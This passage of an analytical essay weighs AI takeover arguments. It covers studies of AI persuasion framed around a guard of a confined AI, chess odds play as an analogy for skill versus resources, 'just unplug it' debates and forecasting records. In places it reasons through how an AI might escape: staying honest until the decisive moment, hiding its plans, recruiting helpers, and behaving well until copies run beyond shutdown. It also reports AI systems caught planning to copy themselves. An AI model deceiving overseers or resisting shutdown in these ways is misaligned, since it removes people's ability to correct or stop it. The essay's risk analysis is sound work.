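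About 76% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average of roughly zero describes few of them well. One difference was format. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single fixed message, which can't respond to a particular reader's objection as a conversation can. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

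The models were also older. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A fixed text written by an old model can have no persuasive effect. When Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 people texts on ten political questions, those written by GPT-4 changed readers' views no more than a neutral text did.

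An AI's persuasiveness also depends on the topic and the side it argues for. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, compared GPT-4's messages with those of professional political consultants. GPT-4 did two or three points better on average. Its messages beat the consultants' by about six points when arguing against vaccine mandates, but had no clear advantage when arguing for them.

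Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model, the format and the subject. None made a significant difference on its own, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies, with conversations much more persuasive than fixed messages. However, this calculation fitted six numbers to only 12 results, and it ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that it may reflect chance patterns in the data. The direct comparison of messages with conversations is better evidence that format matters.

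### When the listener learns to distrust the AI

One of the seven studies did find a clear advantage for AI, but it also found that the advantage shrank. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. On each question, a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer the researchers had chosen, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders also earned money if the quiz taker agreed.

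Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was persuading them and 59.9% of the time when humans were. Claude's lead started at about 13 percentage points but shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans stayed equally persuasive throughout.

Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once people had confidently seen through Claude, they followed it only 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human made almost no difference. This is a problem for an AI that has to deceive the same guard repeatedly. However, Claude's influence did not clearly decline on questions where it argued for the right answer, so an AI that stayed honest until the one occasion that mattered might keep the guard's trust.

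Liu and colleagues also give Claude's more frequent use of words like "completely" and "totally" as a possible explanation for its advantage. People were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of these words, so confidence may account for part of what looks like the effect of information, though word counts alone aren't enough to establish this. A second model, DeepSeek v3, used such words even more often but was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall.

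### What makes a model more persuasive

If persuasiveness rose steeply with general ability, we could expect a superintelligence to be far more persuasive than current models. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best source on this because it compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models trained with more computing power were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, a million times as much computing power would add fewer than ten points.

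Later training, which shapes how a finished model behaves, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the score of a small model that can run on a laptop from about six points to nine, which made it as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

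Giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average and never more than one. This counts somewhat against stories in which the AI wins by finding its guard's hidden weakness. But the models had only details such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their view, which is far less than Datawitch's housemate knew about her when she lost the AI-box game.

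The most persuasive settings also made models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all of these settings would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from lying, since telling one of them to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

### From thirteen points to almost anyone

An average shift of 13 points is large for a single conversation. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, though some of them needed to move only a few points to cross the middle of the scale. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combination had an estimated effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

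Participants in these studies had little to lose by changing their minds about most of the policies, and people with strong views may react differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), moderate and open-minded people seemed easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. The study had only 336 participants, and its researchers call the finding exploratory.

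The quiz comes closest to testing whether an AI can get people to act against their own interests, because accepting the AI's wrong answer cost them money. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. People got 45% wrong when Claude argued for the wrong answer, an increase of about 15 wrong answers in every 100. When humans argued for the wrong answer, the increase was about eight in every 100.

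Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at this kind of persuasion. The humans in the quiz were paid amateurs, so the prediction has not been tested directly, but the AI's wins over debaters and canvassers make it less likely to be correct. Even so, Claude did not change most people's answers when the stakes were a few pence or pounds, and a guard protecting something important would have a much stronger reason to resist.

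#### How long it lasts

The persuasive effects of AI fade over time. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 experiments five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. The effects of human persuasion had also faded.

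This matters a great deal to anyone trying to change how a country votes next year, but much less to an AI that only needs to be released once.

#### People who don't have to listen

In most of these trials, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Most stayed much longer, but they had signed up to have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

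Researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the quiet version would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open argument about 21 in 100.

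Part of the reason is that 40% of the people with the quiet version never saw its message, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than others, even though it tried to persuade them in over twice as many conversations. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open argument. Users also rated the quiet version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the experiment.

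The results of Velez and colleagues are good evidence against stories in which an AI secretly steers a whole population through small hints, at least for current models given a cautious instruction like theirs. They are less relevant to a guard whose job is to read what a confined AI writes, because that situation is closer to open argument, where AI did well.

A guard would at least know what the AI was trying to do, and that helps. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, briefly warned some of their 3,208 participants that a chatbot can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's beliefs by about half, and more thorough training might do better.

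#### Rival persuaders

In all of these trials, nobody argued back on the listener's behalf. Outside them, people can ask a friend, read the other side or consult a second AI. If opposing effects simply subtracted, an AI with an effect of 12.9 points would have a net effect of 4.6 points against an elite debater with an effect of 8.3, and two equally persuasive AI systems would leave people's views unchanged. Real effects are unlikely to combine so simply, but an AI that is very persuasive when unopposed can still have only a small advantage over an opponent. Stories about confined AI usually don't include an opponent.

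Some stories, though, don't require an AI that can persuade almost anyone. An AI that could contact a million people and needed only one helper could ignore everyone who resisted. Average persuasive effects are a poor guide to how easily it would find that helper.

### What a ceiling would look like

AI went well past the human level of persuasion once researchers let newer models hold conversations, although earlier results could reasonably have suggested a ceiling there. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), 24 models wrote 720 messages on ten American political issues. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), mid-sized models were about as persuasive as humans, and the best models of the time were not significantly better. The apparent ceiling was at least partly a limit on what a short fixed message can do.

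Repeating the test with the slowed AI on each new generation of models would be more informative. Over several generations, models might improve greatly at other tasks while the slowed AI kept tying with coached debaters and the full-speed AI stopped improving. If this also happened in conversations lasting hours, and after training specifically for persuasion, it would be strong evidence that the task has a ceiling close to the level of the best humans. If the slowed AI instead pulled further ahead with each generation, the models would be finding better things to say, not just saying more, and any ceiling would be well above that level. As with forecasting, the tie in 2026 fits both possibilities.

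The share of people who resist persuasion matters more than the average effect in judging whether AI could persuade almost anyone. A trial could give randomly chosen people several hundred pounds each, to keep only if they refused a particular request from an AI, and record how many refused each new model. If about the same share always refused while average effects rose, AI would only be getting better at persuading people who were already persuadable. If the share fell steadily towards zero, the stories in which AI can persuade almost anyone would have much better support than they have now. Even then, the trial would only have tested persuasion with money at stake, because no ethics committee would let researchers test whether an AI can talk people into doing serious harm.

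## Whether skill can make up for fewer resources

Many critics doubt that an AI that talked its way out of confinement would defeat people, even if it were cleverer, because it would start without the power stations, armies and computers that people control. A general with ten soldiers usually loses to one with ten thousand, even if the first is far more skilled.

The physicist titotal, who worked through the falling apple, also tested this objection using chess. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023) responds to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought the details of the fight didn't matter because the amateur would lose anyway. titotal replied that he could beat a grandmaster if he had an extra queen.

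Chess players call such a handicap "odds", meaning that the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. titotal's father, a strong tournament player, used to give him odds of a queen when he was a child. Chess suits the question because it has numbers for both skill and resources. Elo ratings measure the gap in skill, and by convention a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each player starts with 39. Chess can therefore show how skill and resources trade off in one game, but the results can't be converted into armies, money or data centres, because nobody has a similar scale for those.

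### An extra queen against Stockfish

titotal put his own rating at about 1,100 and that of Stockfish 14, the engine he played, at 3,549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him about one point in 1.3 million games. He then took pieces away from Stockfish, which played at full strength with a second per move.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's extra material | His results |
|---|---|---|
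| Queen | 30% | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Both bishops | 18% | 2 wins in 4 games |
| One rook | 15% | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games |

When only a knight was missing, he lost every time.

His method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. With an extra queen, he started with 39 points of material against 30. Once both sides had traded their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, which is 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook helped less because a rook usually sits in its corner until late in the game, so he had to survive the opening on nearly equal terms.

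titotal concluded that Miles's argument proves too much. Anyone who says that a sufficiently clever AI could overcome any shortage of resources could have said the same about Stockfish without its queen, and would have been wrong. There is always some imbalance that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He added that people working with a less intelligent AI that they controlled might defeat a much more intelligent one that they didn't. But he thought the experiment showed very little about what would count as a queen in a real conflict. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have often won battles while heavily outnumbered.

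One passage in his essay gives readers reason to doubt the numbers. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman as saying that a handicap is worth less among weaker players because they soon blunder the extra piece away. A knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, but only 300 to a player rated 1,100, who would probably be evenly matched with a 1,400 player giving up a knight. If a queen is worth two or three times as much as a knight, someone rated about 1,900 should be able to give titotal a queen and break even. Stockfish was over 1,600 points stronger, yet it lost nine games out of ten. So either extra skill stops helping long before Stockfish's level, or Stockfish is bad at playing with a handicap.

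### Programs that expect mistakes

The chess engine Stockfish is bad at giving odds, which means starting a game without some of its pieces. Like other ordinary engines, it chooses the move that works best against perfect replies, but a side without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it plays.

Suppose such an engine can choose between a quiet move and a trap. The quiet move leaves it with a 5% chance of winning. The trap gives it a 90% chance if the opponent falls for it and 1% if the opponent finds the right answer. An engine that expects the right answer makes the quiet move. But if the opponent falls for the trap 40% of the time, the trap is worth

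$$0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.6 \times 0.01 \approx 0.37$$

or more than seven times as much. titotal had half anticipated this, since he suggested that a human grandmaster might do better than an engine by choosing traps that he would find difficult.

Volunteers have since built programs that do this, using Leela Chess Zero, a free engine based on the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. At first they adjusted the standard version, which handled missing bishops badly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence". The volunteers then trained separate networks for odds play. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by Kaufman and a colleague, describes how the odds network plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games with a piece missing, against networks that imitate human players, and so learns which good replies people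 tend to miss.

The next improvement, from Joshi (2025) in *Search-contempt*, changed how the program looks ahead. An ordinary search tries the opponent's possible replies and increasingly focuses on the best ones. Joshi's version stops adjusting after a few tries. If by then it has tried a natural but bad reply three times and the correct one twice, it keeps assuming the opponent will choose the bad one 60% of the time. The program can then search deeply for its own best moves without assuming that the opponent sees as much. Joshi tested both versions, each playing without a queen, against a fixed opponent.

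| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary program got worse when it searched more than about 800 positions, because it found the replies that defeated its own traps and stopped setting them. In online games against people, Joshi's change added about 150 rating points.

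This weakens both titotal's argument and Miles's. An engine far above human level had been wasting most of its advantage, so its losses to players with an extra queen were weak evidence of what skill could do. But extra computing power alone didn't fix this, because the program also needed a good model of how people make mistakes. A superintelligence would presumably have one, since predicting people is a cognitive task, but a system could be superhuman at engineering and still lack such a model.

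If titotal repeated his experiment against Leela, he would probably lose. In December 2024 the Leela team rated its queen-odds bot at between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on how much time people had to think. titotal's online rating for slower games was 1,600. If these ratings are on the same scale, he could expect to score about 9% against a bot rated 2,000, compared with the 90% of games he won against Stockfish.

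### Results against masters

The best test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the players each had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move, and were offered money for wins and draws. Leela ran on Kaufman's home computer, playing up to 12 games at once and moving at the pace of a much faster game. In the 31 games it played without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

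Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Under the Elo formula, that corresponds to a 155-point advantage over its opponents, whose average rating was 2,166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2,321. Allowing only for luck, its rating could be anywhere from about 2,220 to 2,460. Twelve of the 17 people who received a rook were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, so 2,321 may be too low.

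Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97%, based on a comparison of their moves with those of a strong engine. Some people who scored 90% to 92% lost. These figures are partly circular, because someone who starts with a winning position and wins has usually made no serious mistake. The report's description of the losses is more informative. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then it usually won through the opponent's further small errors.

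Grandmasters have mostly faced the bots at faster speeds. In blitz, each player typically has three minutes for the whole game plus a second or two per move, and in bullet, about one minute. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 8.5 to 0.5 in January 2025. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost another by 14 to 2. Nakamura then played with an extra rook instead and lost by 9.5 to 4.5. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) says he had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

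Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player to beat Leela, a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually won 20 to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day.

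| Leela started without | Speed | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin | 44% |
| Knight | Blitz | Fabiano Caruana | 94% |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 88% |
| Rook | Classical | Players in Jerusalem | 71% |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 75% |
| Queen (for a knight) | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | 41% |
| Queen | Bullet | Players rated over 3,000 online | 81% |

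Benjamin, who worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match, won his classical match in January 2025 with two wins, five draws and one loss. The figure for the top 50 covers 59 games, probably including Nakamura's. Leela won 39 of them, drew 11 and lost 9.

Most of these reports come from Kaufman, who helps run the bots, though anyone can look up the games. Larger sets of online games are less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs results for many handicaps, but its author suspects that these results overstate Leela's strength. People who start to win regularly move on to a smaller advantage or stop playing, while people who keep losing stay interested. Leela also moves fast, which tempts people to hurry. A reader added that people resign early when a game doesn't affect their rating and a rematch is always available. The 31 games in Jerusalem are better evidence than thousands of casual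 ones because prizes gave people a reason to play seriously.

### Mistakes and thinking time

Skill overcame much larger handicaps than many people expected. One of titotal's readers had guessed that people would still reliably beat an engine trained for queen odds even if somebody spent trillions of dollars on it. A few volunteers with home computers then built one that most people can't beat at blitz. These engines could still improve, for example by studying an opponent's past games to find their weaknesses.

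But a large enough handicap still lets the weaker player win. One commenter on the online data had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess. They beat Leela within about ten games when it played without its bishops and knights, by trading off its few remaining pieces. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 when it gives up a rook, and about 2,600 when it gives up a knight. Many grandmasters should therefore beat Leela if it gives them a rook and plenty of time.

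A handicap of this size lets the weaker player survive more mistakes, but it doesn't improve their moves. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people needed more than 70 moves on average to win a game. Suppose someone has an independent 2% chance of making a serious mistake on each move. The table gives their chance of getting through 70 moves at that rate and at 1%, depending on how many serious mistakes they can make without losing.

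| Mistakes the player can afford | Chance if 2% of moves are mistakes | Chance if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 49% |
| 1 | 59% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 97% |

Real mistakes are not independent, because Leela steers people towards positions where they are likely to err. Still, the table explains why extra pieces and extra time both help so much. Extra pieces increase the number of mistakes a player can make without losing, and more time to think makes mistakes less frequent.

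Time limits have a large effect. Over 40 moves, a player has about 25 times as long to think at the Jerusalem time limit as in blitz. Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2,909 in blitz and 2,321 in Jerusalem. That difference of nearly 600 points is three times what Kaufman thinks Leela loses by giving up a rook instead of a knight. The opponents also differed, so the comparison between blitz and Jerusalem is rough. Leela's most spectacular results do depend on hurried opponents, but it also did well in Jerusalem. *Queen for Knight challenge*, by the chess programmer Whittington (2026), therefore goes too far in arguing that blitz proves nothing because people make silly errors at that speed.

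Who has time to think therefore matters a great deal in a conflict with an AI. In Jerusalem, people had nearly two hours per game, while Leela answered within seconds. Once a conflict began, an AI that thinks faster than people would have the advantage in time as well as skill. People could do most of their thinking beforehand by deciding what to guard and when to shut a system down.

### Where chess stops being a guide

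Chess also differs from a conflict with an AI in ways that change the value of resources.

Both players see the whole board, but an AI could hide its plans. In titotal's strongest scenario for people, they discover a rogue AI early and turn all the world's armies against it. A reader objected that "detecting deceit is a battle of brains", and that a capable AI wouldn't reveal itself while weak. Hidden information therefore mostly favours the AI. It favours people more while the AI is still on its developers' computers, where they can test copies of it in secret.

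Chess players can't invent new pieces, but in a real conflict the abler side would probably invent better weapons or tools, which favours the AI. However, the AI would first need access to laboratories and factories.

Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides, and titotal counts defection and betrayal among the things that favour the more intelligent side. Cortés won in Mexico largely with local allies. An AI that could hire or persuade the people who run a power station wouldn't have to capture it. Alliances could also help humans if they had AI systems of their own that stayed loyal, because the gap in skill would be much smaller.

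A chess player with a handicap has to start at once, when the handicap is largest, but an AI could wait until it had more resources. If companies and governments gave AI systems more and more control over the power grid, the financial system and the internet, it would gain those resources without a fight, a possibility that MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) raises in its title. Waiting is risky for the AI, though, because its developers might replace it with a newer model or improve their security in the meantime, so the delay favours whichever side uses it better.

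Finally, people who lost control of a superintelligence might never get to apply what they had learned. Chess overstates the weaker side's chances most seriously here, because it lets players try again after losing. titotal played about 20 games at rook odds before he managed a draw, and Xiong won the prize only after a bad first day. The AI would also lack practice. Leela became good at odds chess by playing hundreds of thousands of games against imitation humans, and no AI could rehearse taking over the world that often. It could practise parts of a takeover, such as persuasion and hacking, if people gave it that kind of work.

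Together, these differences probably favour the AI, if it is far more able and people don't find out about it early. One of titotal's readers noted that people regularly defeat computer opponents that receive extra resources in strategy video games, which also suggests that skill can make up for fewer resources. But those opponents are often simple programs that aren't comparable to a government.

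### "Just unplug it"

The simplest version of the objection is that people can turn a computer off. President Trump has said that "we always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). People who worry about AI usually take this idea less seriously than they should. Cutting the power takes no cleverness, and it stops any program that runs in a single building, however intelligent the program is.

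Axios replies that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. That makes shutdown harder but not impossible, since somebody owns every data centre. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give two better replies. First, data centres earn money, and companies that caught their AI systems planning to copy themselves elsewhere explained away each incident instead of taking the systems offline. Second, an AI smarter than people would expect them to try to shut it down, so it would behave well until it had copies running on computers that nobody would or could turn off.

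The essay *Can’t we just unplug it?* adds that an AI might gain power too quickly for anyone to react, or that people might become too dependent on it to do without it. It also asks who "we" are and how we would agree. One government might want to shut down a system that another government's hospitals and banks relied on.

Once copies of a rogue AI had spread around the world, the remaining options would be drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the RAND Corporation, considers three: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and deploying a specialised AI against the rogue one. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), an article about the paper, describes their chances of success as mixed and the likely collateral damage as heavy.

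Both sides could agree that unplugging an AI would work early on but not later. They disagree about whether people would have a convincing reason to do it while it still worked. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would make sure they had no such reason. Their critics expect weaker systems to try and fail first, which would give people a warning and a reason to act on it. The dismissed incidents show that a warning isn't always enough. But those systems were too weak to do much harm, so there was little risk in ignoring them, and companies might respond differently to an AI that had already caused a disaster.

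## Whether observers have underestimated AI so far

Whether people would act on a warning depends partly on how well they judge what AI can do, and AI has often surprised the people who study it. Observers can misjudge AI in three ways. They can be wrong about when it will gain an ability, like someone who expected AI to win a mathematics contest in 2035, when it did so in 2025. They can be wrong about how far it will surpass human experts, like someone who expected chess programs to stop improving once they drew level with the world champion. They can also be wrong about the means it will use, like a guard who watches the doors while a prisoner recruits an accomplice by letter.

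The thought experiments depend only on how far AI's abilities will exceed ours and what means it will use, not on when it arrives, though writers often treat mistakes about all three as one tendency to underestimate AI. If a superintelligence could talk its way past any guard, it could do so whether it arrived in 2030 or in 2130. If AI reaches a milestone ten years earlier than forecast, that is a good reason to prepare earlier, but it is not evidence of how capable AI will eventually be.

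### Forecasts with known outcomes

The best records come from forecasting tournaments, because the organisers collect predictions before anyone knows the answers. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

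| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The forecasts for the four outcomes were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimates how fast language models are improving will probably be wrong on all four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures would put it at about 1 in 500.

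The forecasters were too optimistic about some other new technologies, so distrust of new technology doesn't easily explain why they underestimated AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. More likely, the superforecasters assumed that little would change, which is usually a good assumption. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about things that change more slowly than AI test scores.

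Later forecasters were closer. In August 2024, 21 people answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), and their median answer was December 2025. The OpenAI model that reached gold level in July 2025 was an unreleased experiment, so it didn't settle that question, but it showed that their timing was about right. Willison recorded its score as 35 out of 42. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI applied the rules for human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet.

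All of this evidence concerns when AI would reach particular milestones. A gold medal puts a system level with the best school students in the world, so even a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance might have had a sound view of how far AI would eventually go. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity.

### How far AI went past mathematicians

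The mathematics of 2026 is better evidence about distance, because the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of the problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. By the start of December, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any previous full year was four.

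| Rank of problem | Share resolved per year, 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 5 of 10 |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 4 of 20 |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 23 of 70 |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 63 of 200 |

A high rate doesn't by itself mean that AI is better than the best mathematicians at any one problem. A university that hired ten thousand competent mathematicians would also solve more problems, especially neglected ones. If that were the whole explanation, AI should have done much better on obscure problems than on famous ones, but Binder found that it did about equally well on both. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Generations of mathematicians had already worked on it, so extra labour alone is a poor explanation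 for the proof.

The companies also didn't have to spend much on most problems. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that the computing for a successful solution cost $110 on average, although the labs release little information and the estimate is very uncertain. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was an exception at about $2.7 million.

Binder's count does not support the suspicion some people had that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, so a machine might find one by trying a vast number of candidates without understanding much. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives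 almost the same share, 21%, for the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

Specialists were surprised by how far the results went, as well as by how soon they came. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called one of OpenAI's results something he had thought was "complete science fiction". Underestimating how far AI can go matters for the thought experiments, but this example comes from a field where an AI can do all its work by thinking and calculating.

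### Whether experts could follow the Jacobian counterexample

An AI could surpass people by finding things they couldn't find, or by finding things they couldn't understand even after seeing them. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in 2026 with Anthropic's model Fable, helps distinguish these possibilities.

The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map is reversible near every point, meaning that two different points very close together never end up in the same place, then it is reversible as a whole. This can fail for other kinds of maps, as a spiral staircase seen from above shows. Neighbouring steps cover different parts of the floor, but a step one full turn higher covers the same part as the one below it.

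The counterexample takes three numbers and returns three:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

To show that it isn't reversible, we only need two points that end up in the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). So does (1, −3/2, 13/2). For that point 1 + *xy* is −1/2 and 4 + 3*xy* is also −1/2, so the first of the three results is

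$$\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 \times \tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac{9}{4} \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

and the other two come to zero in the same way. The remaining step is to check that the map is reversible near every point. This is true if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, and here it is always −2.

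A student could do all of this in an afternoon, but finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that a general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The map consists of three polynomials, which gives 360 coefficients, still far fewer than 1,329. Tao writes that the example looks like "a massive miracle" and that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

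Other mathematicians soon explained the example in geometric terms. Tao then rewrote the explanation to use little advanced algebra and as few surprising coincidences as he could, though he says some remarkable phenomena remain. So people could understand the counterexample even though they had failed to find one in 87 years.

Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in TIS-100, a game in which players write tiny programs for a grid of simple processors. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) tested 16 language models on 55 of the game's puzzles without showing them the best human solutions, which players had been refining for a decade. On 18 puzzles, the models found new solutions that no known solution beat on every measure of efficiency. Within days, players had studied the models' programs and improved on most of them.

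Sometimes the methods AI uses are familiar too. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that his favourite trick is to replace a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. He recognised the trick at once but had not thought of using it on these problems.

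Some of the new proofs may be much harder to follow. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) leaves open whether and when the relevant mathematicians will understand the ideas in all 372 papers. However, long before AI could help, mathematicians had already produced a proof that nobody fully understood. It classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and runs to tens of thousands of pages by many people. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math used AI to turn the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. The company found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

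Mathematics is also the field where we should least expect solutions that people can't recognise. A proof counts only if a person or a program can check it, whereas people in the eleventh century could check a sketch of an air conditioner only by building one. A plan for a company or a vaccine is more like the sketch. The Jacobian example shows that people can understand a result that was far beyond their ability to find, but we can't assume they could also understand a superintelligence's plans outside mathematics.

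### Ways in that nobody planned

Computer security offers some evidence about means, because attackers succeed by doing something defenders didn't prepare for. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

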